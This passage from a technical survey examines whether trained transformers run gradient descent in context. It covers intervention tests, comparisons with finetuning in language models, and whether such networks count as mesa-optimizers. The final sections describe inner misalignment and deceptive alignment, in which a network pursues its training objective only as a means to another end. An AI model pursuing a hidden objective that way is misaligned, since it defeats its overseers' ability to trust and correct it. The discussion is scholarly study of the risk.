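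Such maps have limits in practice. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from their training data. In another task, even the nonlinear maps stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that begins by copying an entire input. Sutter and colleagues suspect that those maps were too small. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained language model.

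Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but is not used by the rest of the model. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Exchanging the combined coordinate then makes the verb depend on gender, as if the model had a rule linking the two.

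The same thing could happen with gradient descent. Suppose a network arrives at the prediction 0.875 for the base prompt above by some other method. One entry c of its residual stream holds an unused copy of w₁, and the network adds another entry p directly to its prediction. Now describe the state by c and

q = p − 0.25c

This map is linear and reversible. If we replace c with its value from the source prompt and keep q fixed, c rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and p has to rise by 0.25. The prediction becomes 1.125, as gradient descent requires. But no later layer uses c, so the connection between c and the prediction comes from the map.

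Changing c while holding p fixed would expose the error, because the change would have no effect. In a real network the two entries would be directions among hundreds, so experimenters would first have to separate them. *Parasite Features* reports that alignment search using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations found such spurious features in pretrained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

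### Limiting the maps and combining the tests

One response is to limit the maps further. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant quantities linearly, but they see no general principle for deciding how complex a map can be. Regression is an easier case because hand-built designs specify where each quantity should be, so experimenters could choose the map from a design before intervening. If they had to train a map, they could fit it using exchanges of w₁ on ordinary prompts, then test it with exchanges of w₂ or on prompts with different eigenvalues. A map that supplied the algorithm, rather than finding it in the network, would probably fail at least some of these tests, as the maps for names did.

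Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria. An explanation should account for all of the network's states, or there should be causal evidence that whatever it omits does not matter. They doubt that simplicity will be enough, since it did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also point to a proposal by Vilas and colleagues that an explanation should pass several different kinds of test. For gradient descent, these could include interventions, the rate of improvement across layers, and predictions for unusual eigenvalues. Each test has known weaknesses, but an algorithm that the network does not run is less likely to pass all of them with the same step sizes.

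Sun and Toneva take another approach, which compares two networks without naming the algorithm of either. Because one network can fit several explanations, they compare sets of networks that share an explanation. From each of the two networks, they generate variants that should work in the same way, and then measure how well a linear function can convert one network's internal states into another's. If the two original networks work alike, a variant should be as close to the other network's variants as to its own siblings. Their score, called congruity, is

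1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of comparisons in which a variant is closer to its sibling. The score is 1 if p is one half, and 0 if the sibling is always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on transformers they had programmed by hand, so they knew which procedure each one used. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sorted the list first, and two used counting to detect duplicates. For each procedure, they generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate. The average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting procedures, corresponding to p of about 0.79 and 0.995. The score therefore separated procedures that were hard to tell apart by their outputs, and it also reflected the similarity among the sorting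 procedures.

One could use the same method to compare a trained regression network with hand-built versions of gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method. Generating variants of a trained network is harder, though, because researchers must first find out which parts they can change without changing how it works. The score also depends on how networks store their states. If one network stores weight vectors and another stores residuals, the two could receive a low score even though both run gradient descent. The conversion from weight vectors to residuals depends on the example inputs, so no single linear function works for every prompt.

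Another reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. If two algorithms both predict a network's outputs and the effects of changing its states, either will do for someone who wants to predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They also note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds.

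This answer works for some pairs of explanations. Whether a network runs gradient descent on weights or on residuals may not matter if both descriptions correctly predict the effect of every change to the network. But the answer is poor for gradient descent and Newton's method, because changing w₁ has different effects in the two algorithms. If both seem to pass the intervention test, either the experimenters have tried too few interventions or the maps between the network and the algorithms are performing part of the computation.

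### Interventions on in-context regression so far

No study appears to have run the full intervention test on in-context regression, which would involve swapping the successive estimates, residuals or inverse estimates between prompts and comparing the results with the predictions of gradient descent and competing algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues compared weights and outputs, and Fu and colleagues based their case for a second-order method on readouts from each layer. Neither analysis involves changing the network's state during the forward pass.

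The closest experiment is from *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), which trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 numbers per token, to predict y = wx from noiseless examples. The aim was to find out whether the networks use w at all, since the problem can be solved without it. If the example is x = 2 and y = 6 and the query is x = 4, a network can divide 6 by 2 to get w = 3, then multiply by 4. It can also divide the query by the example input to get 2, then multiply 6 by 2.

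Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a function that predicts a network's internal states from w and w². They then used it to alter the states as if the slope w were 0.5 in every prompt, and divided the network's prediction by the query to see which slope it had applied. In four networks, the slope changed to 0.5. The intervention partly worked in five others and failed in 16. Some networks encoded w², which is the same for 0.5 and −0.5, and their predictions showed both slopes.

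The four successes are strong evidence that those networks use an internal estimate of w. The 16 failures are harder to interpret. Those networks may not use w, they may hold other copies of it, or the intervention may have damaged other information in the same states. Even the successes don't show which method computes the estimate. With one coordinate and no noise, a single division gives w exactly, and gradient descent and Newton's method would both end at the same value. To tell these methods apart, experimenters would have to change an estimate before it is finished.

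Small transformers allow more thorough causal tests. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced which connections matter in networks that predict the next state in a sequence, then added and removed connections one at a time to check the proposed circuits. Some proposed connections were unnecessary, and adding a missing one substantially improved another circuit. In the simplest case, attention averaged the states in the prompt, and a feed-forward network turned the average into a prediction.

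For regression, experimenters could start with the five-layer linear network whose outputs von Oswald and colleagues matched with GD++. Its tokens contain only the inputs and one output entry, so experimenters would know where to intervene without training a map. After the second layer, they could restore the example and query inputs to their original values and leave the output entries alone. This would change nothing in plain gradient descent, which never alters the inputs. In GD++, it would undo the transformations that make the later steps effective, and experimenters could use the fitted constants to predict how much larger the final error should be on each prompt.

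## Evidence from pretrained language models

Researchers trained the transformers in the previous sections to solve regression problems. A pretrained language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, yet it can also adapt to examples in its prompt. Given a few film reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative", it can label a new one. In an online reply about the paper he wrote with colleagues, von Oswald limited its claim about gradient descent to the simple problems they had studied, and said he was still looking for a way to test it in pretrained models.

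At about the same time, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models implicitly finetune themselves on the examples in the prompt. Finetuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights by gradient descent. This claim is much larger than the one about regression, although both use the phrase "gradient descent". In the regression experiments, the supposed descent updates an estimate of w, which may be only 20 numbers, whereas Dai and colleagues argue that in-context learning resembles descent on the language model's own weights.

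### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Their argument begins with the regrouping described earlier, which shows that a gradient step changes a linear layer's output by a sum that has the form of linear attention. In this sum, the keys are the training inputs and the values are derivatives of the loss, up to a constant factor.

Dai and colleagues apply this in reverse. They drop the softmax and split a head's output into a sum over the tokens of the query text and a sum over the tokens of the examples. If W₀ is the sum of vⱼkⱼᵀ over the query text and ΔW is the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ over the examples, the output is

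(W₀ + ΔW)q

They interpret W₀ as the weights that the head would apply without examples, and ΔW as an update. They call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients".

This identity holds for every linear attention head, trained or not, even if the head's values aren't derivatives of any useful loss. On the small regression prompt, a head that takes one gradient step predicts 5.5. If we reverse the sign of its values, it predicts −5.5, which is much further from the right answer of 4, but the same algebra still rewrites the head as a weight update. The algebra also works if the prompt contains a recipe instead of examples.

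One can always invent a loss that makes the update a gradient step, such as

−Σᵢ vᵢ·(Wkᵢ)

But this loss is linear in W, so it generally has no minimum and its gradient is the same for every W. Gradient descent on this loss does not correct errors. The interpretation of W₀ is also exact only in the first layer, because in later layers the tokens of the query text already carry information from the examples.

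*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates a later theorem that keeps the softmax. In the theorem, the output of softmax attention equals the prediction of a reference model, Wφ(x), after one gradient step, where φ is a feature map whose inner products give the exponential scores in softmax. The paper treats this as confirmation that in-context learning and gradient descent are equivalent. The theorem removes an approximation that Dai and colleagues needed, but like their result, it is an identity that also holds for untrained heads, so it can't show that training has produced a learning algorithm.

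### The comparison with finetuning

Dai and colleagues also tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification tasks. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt, and separately finetuned the same model on the same examples. The finetuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. It used each example once, in the same order and with the same template as in the prompt.

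Dai and colleagues list four properties that in-context learning and finetuning share: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, process them in the same order and act on attention. The first restates the algebra. The other three are choices they made when designing the finetuning. Such choices can make a comparison fairer, but they are not findings about language models.

In-context learning and finetuning mostly differed in accuracy, with in-context learning more accurate in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model got 70.5 per cent right without examples, 73.9 per cent after finetuning and 92.7 per cent with examples in the prompt. Part of the gap may come from how Dai and colleagues chose the examples, since they tried seven sets and kept the one that worked best in the prompt.

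They nevertheless found that examples in the prompt corrected most of the answers that finetuning corrected, 86 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. But any method that answered every question correctly would score 100 per cent on this measure, however it worked. For the smaller model on the film reviews, the score was 91.8 per cent, slightly below its accuracy on all the questions.

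The other measures compare what happens inside the model. Dai and colleagues recorded how the examples changed each attention layer's output, and how finetuning changed it. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, but about zero for random changes. The two methods' attention to the example tokens also had a rank correlation of about 0.2, compared with zero for random weights.

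Random changes are too weak a baseline. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost any given direction, so even a slight relationship will beat it. A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of about 78 degrees, which is still close to a right angle. Both methods also make the model more likely to answer "Positive" or "Negative" instead of some unrelated word, which could be enough to make the two changes slightly similar. A better baseline would be another change that improves performance on the same task without using gradients.

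Dai and colleagues also used their interpretation to design a new kind of attention. Gradient descent with momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, so they added a decaying sum of past values to attention. In models with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. However, the extra term gives more weight to recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models. The improvement is therefore not evidence for the gradient-descent interpretation over this simpler explanation.

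### Untrained networks and a biased measure

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the smaller GPT model with a stronger baseline, a network that had not been trained. Such a network can't learn in context, so a learned algorithm can't be the reason for any similarity it shows. They also tested a network that kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and normalization layers. With measures they had corrected, the average similarities over five tasks were:

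| Network | Changes in attention outputs | Changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The trained and untrained networks had the same average similarity for attention outputs. For attention weights, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one, but most of the difference came from a single task. The similarity in attention outputs that Dai and colleagues reported is therefore not evidence that the model learned an algorithm in training.

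One correction concerned how they measured the changes. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the original output, and this can create similarity between unrelated changes. Suppose the original output is z, and we add to it two random vectors, r and r′, which are at right angles to z and to each other. If each has a squared length three times that of z, both sums are twice as long as z. After scaling, the two changes are

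(r − z)/(2|z|) and (r′ − z)/(2|z|)

Both contain −z, so their cosine is 1/4, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. In the actual GPT model, removing the scaling reduced the average similarity over six tasks from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that a layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed, while the gradient for a layer in ordinary finetuning also depends on all the later layers. A forward pass therefore can't straightforwardly reproduce those gradients layer by layer.

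Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent without this problem. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, and updates that layer using only that prediction's error. This raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of changes in attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. They acknowledge that these scores are still low and that the increase may have irrelevant causes. Their results undermine the evidence for implicit finetuning, but don't exclude a looser correspondence, because the measures are based on the assumption that the two methods match at every layer.

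### From regression designs to LLaMA

Shen and colleagues ask whether results on regression apply to models trained on text. Training on regression directly rewards a network for using the examples in its prompt, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text and might use methods other than gradient descent. This difference is a good reason to seek separate evidence about language models, but it is not evidence that they don't use gradient descent.

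Shen and colleagues also argue that the hand-built weights are very different from those of real language models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, the design of von Oswald and colleagues would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. In the actual model, far fewer entries were even close to zero. One matrix in the design also includes the factor η/n, so it would have to change with the number of examples, n. In another language model, GPT-J, the ability to learn in context stayed about the same during part of training while the weights kept changing.

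These observations rule out the literal design in those models, but many different sets of weights can implement the same algorithm. If we rotate the vectors in a linear transformer's residual stream and adjust its matrices to match, most of the zeros disappear and the predictions stay the same. Softmax attention can also supply the factor 1/n without any change in the weights, because it takes an average.

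Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied when Shen and colleagues gave it the same eight news examples in ten different orders. This rules out exact gradient descent of that kind. Order does matter when finetuning on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, but in-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than two methods of this type that Shen and colleagues tested. A rough approximation to gradient descent could still depend on order, because the causal mask lets later examples draw on earlier ones but not the reverse.

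In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with finetuning on up to eight examples from four text classification tasks. They finetuned either all of LLaMA-7B or only the value matrix of one layer, for 200 passes through the examples. They measured accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and a score that also compares the probabilities of the shared tokens. In-context learning was generally more accurate than finetuning. Two in-context runs with the same examples in different orders also agreed more in their token predictions than in-context learning did with any finetuned model.

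The accuracy gap is good evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to this kind of finetuning. With eight examples, the fully finetuned model got only 42 per cent of news topics right, and even with 512 it reached only 69 per cent. The overlap scores are less informative, because Shen and colleagues also found little overlap between most pairs of models finetuned with different step sizes and numbers of passes. Low overlap therefore doesn't rule out that both methods are gradient descent.

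The experiment also doesn't test whether LLaMA-7B runs gradient descent on a small internal problem. In the design of von Oswald and colleagues, the value matrix contains the starting vector w₀, the later estimates exist only in temporary values, and the loss is the squared error on the examples. The experiment instead finetunes a whole value matrix to predict text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the parts of the model that gradient descent might update, and describe the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

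### Weight updates that reproduce a prompt

More recent papers derive exact weight updates without simplifying attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the query alone, and a′ the output when the prompt also contains examples. The feed-forward network then receives Wa′ instead of Wa. The same result follows without the examples if we add to W the matrix

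W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

because multiplying this matrix by a gives W(a′ − a). The matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. It is also the smallest change to W that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

For example, let W be the single row (3, 2), and let its input be a = (1, 0) without the examples and a′ = (1, 1) with them. The result is 3 without the examples and 5 with them. Changing W to (5, 2) gives 5 without the examples, but so does changing it to (5, 100). Another query with a = (0, 1) and the same a′ needs a different update, because the weights (5, 2) give 2 instead of 5.

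The analogy with finetuning is weakest here because a finetuned model uses one set of new weights for every query, whereas Dherin and colleagues need a new update for each. They also fitted a single update to up to 100 queries in a one-layer regression transformer. Fitting it to more queries made it work better on new ones, but it was still an approximation.

The result is an identity. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds even for a newly initialized network, and that the network never carries out the update. They also write the successive updates that correspond to adding tokens to the prompt as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. For example, a change from 3 to 7 is a gradient descent step on the loss −4w with step size 1, and a change from 7 to 2 is the same kind of step on the loss 5w. For linear attention,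 they chose weights that make the update a least-squares gradient step, but this again shows only what a transformer can express.

Their experimental evidence is a correlation. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the implicit updates with those from finetuning the feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both reduced the error similarly and pointed in similar directions. This is more informative than the identity, because the updates could have pointed in different directions. But the result comes from a small regression network, and a comparison with an untrained one would help show how much of the alignment comes from training.

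*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the identity to any token position and any layer of a more realistic transformer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to the designs of current language models and tested it on Gemma 3 and Falcon. In one test, the researchers asked Gemma for a weather forecast for Mars, then removed the prompt and computed new weights for each token of the answer. With 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model chose the same tokens as the original model had with the prompt.

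To calculate these weights, however, Goldwaser and colleagues first run the model with the prompt, record each layer's output, and then solve for weights that reproduce those outputs. Because the procedure starts from the result of in-context learning, it doesn't show how the model arrived at that result. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates would work, and that their equivalence does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

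### Tests of how models use examples

If language models learned from examples by gradient descent, the labels should matter. Min and colleagues, as cited by Dherin and colleagues, found that replacing the labels with random ones did not greatly reduce performance. This suggests that the examples often help a model recognize a task it already knows. But Wei and colleagues found that larger models begin to follow switched labels, so the result doesn't hold for all language models.

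In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three language models with two simple classifiers trained on the same examples: logistic regression, which they use to represent gradient descent, and a nearest-neighbor method. The language models agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbor method, which Narnoli and Surdeanu take as evidence that attention behaves more like that method than like gradient descent.

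This is also a correlation, and it is hard to interpret. For each query, the prompt contained the most similar examples, and the classifiers received the same ones. The nearest-neighbor method took a majority vote, so agreeing with it means choosing the most common label in the prompt. The agreement was also highest when the examples were very relevant to the query, which is when different methods are likely to find the same answer. On one set of film reviews with ten examples, the language models were 90 to 93 per cent accurate and the classifiers 72 to 73 per cent, so the models were clearly using knowledge from outside the prompt.

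A regression test would be closer to the original claim. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes one that compares the language model TinyLlama with one gradient step and GD++, but reports no results for it. The test compares only average errors, which can be equal even if the predictions differ.

*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that, in larger models, in-context learning from a few examples depends mainly on "function-vector heads", attention heads whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task. A model that only had to identify a familiar task could use such a vector without improving an estimate step by step. But knowing which heads matter doesn't show how they compute the vector.

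A more specific prediction of gradient descent is that surprising examples should have larger effects, because they produce larger errors. Psychologists have found this pattern in people, who tend to reuse sentence structures they have just encountered. The tendency is stronger when the structure is unusual for the verb, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect. According to Narnoli and Surdeanu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in language models and took it as a sign of learning from errors. This evidence is about behavior, but it tests whether the size of an update depends on an error, which the algebra of Dai and colleagues leaves open.

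*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) studies this question using steering vectors, which researchers extract from a model's internal states and can add back to change its behavior. The experiment alters how strongly a vector represents a verb's preference for one structure and measures how the model's later choice of structure changes. Unlike the similarity scores, this tests a mechanism, because it changes the supposed cause. But even a clear dependence on error would not single out gradient descent, since the Sherman–Morrison method for least squares, for example, also changes its estimate of w in proportion to the error on each new example.

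## Whether a match with gradient descent shows a learned inner optimizer

Gradient descent is an optimization algorithm, so a network that runs it in its forward pass would seem to be an optimizer itself. AI safety researchers had worried about these networks for some years before the regression experiments, because nobody directly chooses what such a network optimizes. Some took the experiments as the first real example of one.

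### What a mesa-optimizer is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is itself an optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective that the system represents explicitly. A chess program that tries out possible moves and plays the one with the best evaluation is an optimizer. So is the training process, which searches through possible weights.

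The definition of a mesa-optimizer concerns a system's internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. Similarly, training selects an image classifier for low error, but the classifier does not usually search for anything. Matching gradient descent's predictions therefore cannot by itself show that a network is a mesa-optimizer.

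The danger is that a mesa-optimizer's objective, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that looks for red things would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door. Inner alignment is their term for the problem of making the two objectives agree. They are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a network pursues the training objective only as a means to some other end.

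### How the claim spread

In the abstract of their paper on regression, first released in December 2022, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes a reader, davidad, who called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The summary is more cautious, noting that von Oswald and colleagues had really examined the mechanism only in single-layer, attention-only networks.

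*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, makes a stronger claim, describing "overwhelming evidence" that transformers can solve simple supervised learning tasks by mesa-optimization. The agenda adds that it is unclear whether training on language has the same result, and that researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use even for linear regression. But the studies it cites include proofs about hand-designed weights and comparisons of outputs, and neither shows that a trained network searches for anything.

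### A test with next-token prediction

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, investigated whether training a network only to predict the next token, as language models are trained, also produces an internal optimizer. They generated sequences of vectors in which each vector is roughly the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix W,

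sₜ₊₁ = Wsₜ + noise

and drew a new W for every sequence. Other versions of the task hid part of each vector or added a nonlinear transformation.

Their mesa-optimization hypothesis is that the network forms an estimate Φ of W in its temporary values, by using gradients to reduce

L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ |sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ|²

where the sum runs over the part of the sequence seen so far. It then predicts the next vector as Φsₜ. To do this, the network first has to bring each vector together with the one before it. Von Oswald and colleagues found that it does. After the first layer of a seven-layer softmax transformer, a linear probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the current token, and the layer's attention was concentrated on those two positions.

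The evidence for learned gradient descent is strongest for a single layer of linear attention. Given pairs of neighboring vectors, the layer learned both a starting matrix and how to take almost exactly one gradient step from it. In six-layer linear networks, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy, so training had found a highly regular algorithm. But they found the resulting formula difficult to interpret as optimization, and turned to probes.

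The probes recovered the next vector more accurately from later layers, as one would expect if the network improved its estimate step by step. They also recovered the current input multiplied by an approximate matrix inverse, a quantity that an efficient solver would compute. However, von Oswald and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer. Discussing similar results in language models, a commenter on the post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* points out that each layer of almost any network computes features more useful for the final answer than the one before, so separately trained probes should improve with depth whether or not the network revises a prediction. A single probe that worked at every layer would be more convincing, because the network would then have to keep its prediction in a consistent form.

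Von Oswald and colleagues also compared softmax transformers of three and seven layers with three and seven steps of a designed algorithm. As the sequences got longer, the average errors of the transformers and the algorithm fell in almost the same way. The match is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers, but two different procedures can still have the same average error.

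Another experiment replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy its output. When the vectors had enough coordinates, replacing any layer after the first made little difference. This is evidence against the rival explanation that the network looks up the most similar earlier vector and repeats what followed it, because that lookup needs a sharply nonlinear softmax. But nearly linear attention is also enough for many procedures other than gradient descent.

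The researchers then designed a "mesa-layer", which solves a regularized least squares problem exactly in one layer. They reasoned that if transformers approximate this solution over many layers, building it in should improve them. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer performed best of the models they compared. However, regularized least squares is the right way to estimate W from these sequences, so the mesa-layer would have helped whether or not ordinary transformers approximate that solution.

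Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a concrete toy model in which mesa-optimization occurs, and say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting. In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald stated the hypothesis for next-token prediction in general, but acknowledged that the team had not really studied it in language models. He also acknowledged that the probe result he showed was cherry-picked.

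### The argument as a chain

To get from the regression experiments to a safety concern about language models takes several steps:

1. A trained transformer's predictions match those of gradient descent.
2. So it runs gradient descent.
3. So it searches for something that scores well on an internal objective.
4. Language models do the same.
5. So their internal objectives could be misaligned with the objective used in training.

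Transformers' predictions match those of gradient descent in many experiments, but this seldom establishes that a network runs gradient descent. The clearest exception is single linear layers, where the trained weights also match. In deeper softmax networks, other solvers fit the evidence at least as well. Even if a network does run gradient descent, whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as search and as an internal objective.

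### Whether a fixed objective is enough

The LessWrong summary also quotes an objection by the blogger nostalgebraist, who thinks an optimizer should be able to adapt when its objective changes. Otherwise one could say that any program optimizes some function, by choosing a function that is highest when the program does what it does anyway. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about bottle caps, which perfectly "optimize" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

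Nostalgebraist accepts that the networks implement gradient descent on squared error, as one fixed procedure. On this view, they lack a general gradient descent procedure that could also be applied to other objectives. For three examples that all have the input 1, with outputs 1, 2 and 9, the weight with the smallest squared error is the mean output, 4, while the weight with the smallest absolute error is the median, 2. A linear network that runs gradient descent on squared error moves toward 4, and it contains no separate objective that one could replace to make it move toward 2. For absolute error, each example's contribution to the gradient depends only on whether the prediction is too high or too low, which linear attention cannot compute exactly.

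One reply is that gradient descent on a fixed objective is still optimization. The essay *The ground of optimization* describes a computer that calculates the square root of two by taking gradient steps on a function whose minimum is there. With the function (x² − 2)², a starting guess of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the next guesses are 1.4, 1.422 and 1.409. This program cannot find the square root of three unless someone rewrites it, but it clearly improves its guess by a definite standard.

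The reply also shows how calling a network an optimizer can be informative. If something disturbs one of the guesses, later steps bring the guesses back toward the square root of two. Similarly, a network that takes several gradient steps should partly correct a change to its estimate of w, by an amount that experimenters can predict. A function invented afterwards to fit a program's behavior gives no such prediction. A network can therefore be an optimizer in a meaningful sense even if nobody can give it a new objective.

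But nostalgebraist is right about the wording of the definition. Hubinger and colleagues require the system to represent its objective explicitly, and a layer can compute the gradient of squared error without computing the squared error itself. A general search procedure with a separate objective could be used to optimize many different things, but if squared error is built into the arithmetic of every layer, finding the procedure gives very little evidence about whether the network could optimize anything else.

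A single step from zero is an even weaker case, because the network never tests a candidate and corrects it. Zheng and colleagues still call a one-layer network that takes one such step a mesa-optimizer, and say their convergence theorem verifies the mesa-optimization hypothesis. They use the term whenever a forward pass is equivalent to optimizing an inner objective, and the evidence they cite includes experiments in which transformers performed about as well as least squares. Used this way, the term could apply to a network because of its outputs alone, which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to rule out.

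### Optimizers without gradient descent, and answers without search

Finding that a transformer doesn't run gradient descent also doesn't show whether it searches. If Fu and colleagues are right that deep softmax transformers run something like Newton's method, then those transformers don't run plain gradient descent, but they still improve an estimate over many steps. A network that fits a line with the closed-form formula, as some of Hagiwara's networks may, reaches the same answer by calculating averages and dividing, without comparing candidates.

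| Procedure | Gradient descent? | Improves an estimate repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero | Yes | No |
| Many gradient steps | Yes | Yes |
| Iterative Newton | No | Yes |
| Closed-form line fit | No | No |

Gradient descent, Newton's method and a closed-form solution can all give the least squares prediction. Evidence against gradient descent is therefore not evidence against an inner optimizer, since the transformer could be using Newton's method. Nor is a perfect match with gradient descent's final answer evidence for an inner optimizer, because a closed-form solution gives the same answer without optimizing step by step. *Foundational Challenges* mentions a disagreement over which algorithm transformers use. This disagreement doesn't weaken the paper's main claim if the only candidates are gradient descent and Newton's method, but it does if a closed-form solution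 is also possible.

It can even be unclear which objective a network would be optimizing. In the multi-layer algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues designed for next-token prediction, most layers do not revise Φ. They repeatedly improve a vector z so that it comes closer to solving

Az = sₜ

where the matrix A depends on the earlier vectors in the sequence. One can describe this as gradient descent on the function ½zᵀAz − zᵀsₜ. But the algorithm doesn't use the pairing of each vector with its successor, which defines the prediction problem, until a final gradient step. So most of the search is for a solution to a set of linear equations, although the whole procedure ends up close to the minimum of a regularized prediction error.

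The memorizing predictor from the task-diversity experiments is also hard to classify. When noise is low, it in effect picks the stored weight vector with the lowest squared error on the examples. This fits the words "searching" and "objective" better than a gradient step does, but researchers usually treat this predictor as the alternative to learning a general algorithm.

### From regression to language

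The evidence is much weaker for language models. Shen and colleagues found that the order of examples affects in-context learning in a real language model differently from how it affects gradient descent, and the similarities Dai and colleagues reported between in-context learning and finetuning are weak.

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* makes the more basic objection that Dai and colleagues never say what function the supposed gradients are gradients of. It compares calling attention layers "meta-gradient updates" to calling a rock in a pipe a utility optimizer. The omission is decisive for the safety argument, because nobody can ask whether a model's objective agrees with the one used in training without saying what the model is supposed to be minimizing.

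In regression, the inputs, outputs and errors are obvious. Now suppose a prompt lists three countries with their capitals and then names a fourth. The language model probably learned the fourth capital during training, and the examples mainly show which fact to give. *Foundational Challenges* treats explanations like this, in which a model recognizes or retrieves something it already learned, as the main rival to mesa-optimization. Neither theory explains all in-context learning. The paper points out that task recognition doesn't account well for learning new tasks, or for learning from feedback instead of examples. It calls for more rigorous ways to distinguish mesa-optimization from other forms of in-context learning.

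The next-token prediction experiments are somewhat closer to language modeling, because the training objective has the same form. But their data were vectors generated by simple equations, for which least squares is close to the best possible method. No equally simple method is known to be best for predicting text, so there is less reason to expect language models to learn one particular solver.

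Language models can also compare several plans in writing before they act. This is search in a more ordinary sense, and it could satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' definition if the comparison determines what the model does. Researchers can investigate this by studying the written reasoning and its effects. Whether a single forward pass contains gradient descent on squared error has little bearing on it.

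### Fitting a prompt and pursuing a goal

In regression, too, the internal objective can differ from the training objective. The network is trained to predict the query's output well, while the supposed inner optimizer reduces the error on the examples. Suppose inputs have one coordinate, the true weight and the noise both have variance 1, and the prompt contains a single example with x = 1 and y = 3. A weight of 3 fits the example exactly, but the best weight for predicting new outputs is 1.5. A network that fully minimized squared error on the examples would therefore overfit. Training can prevent this by making the network stop early or add a penalty.

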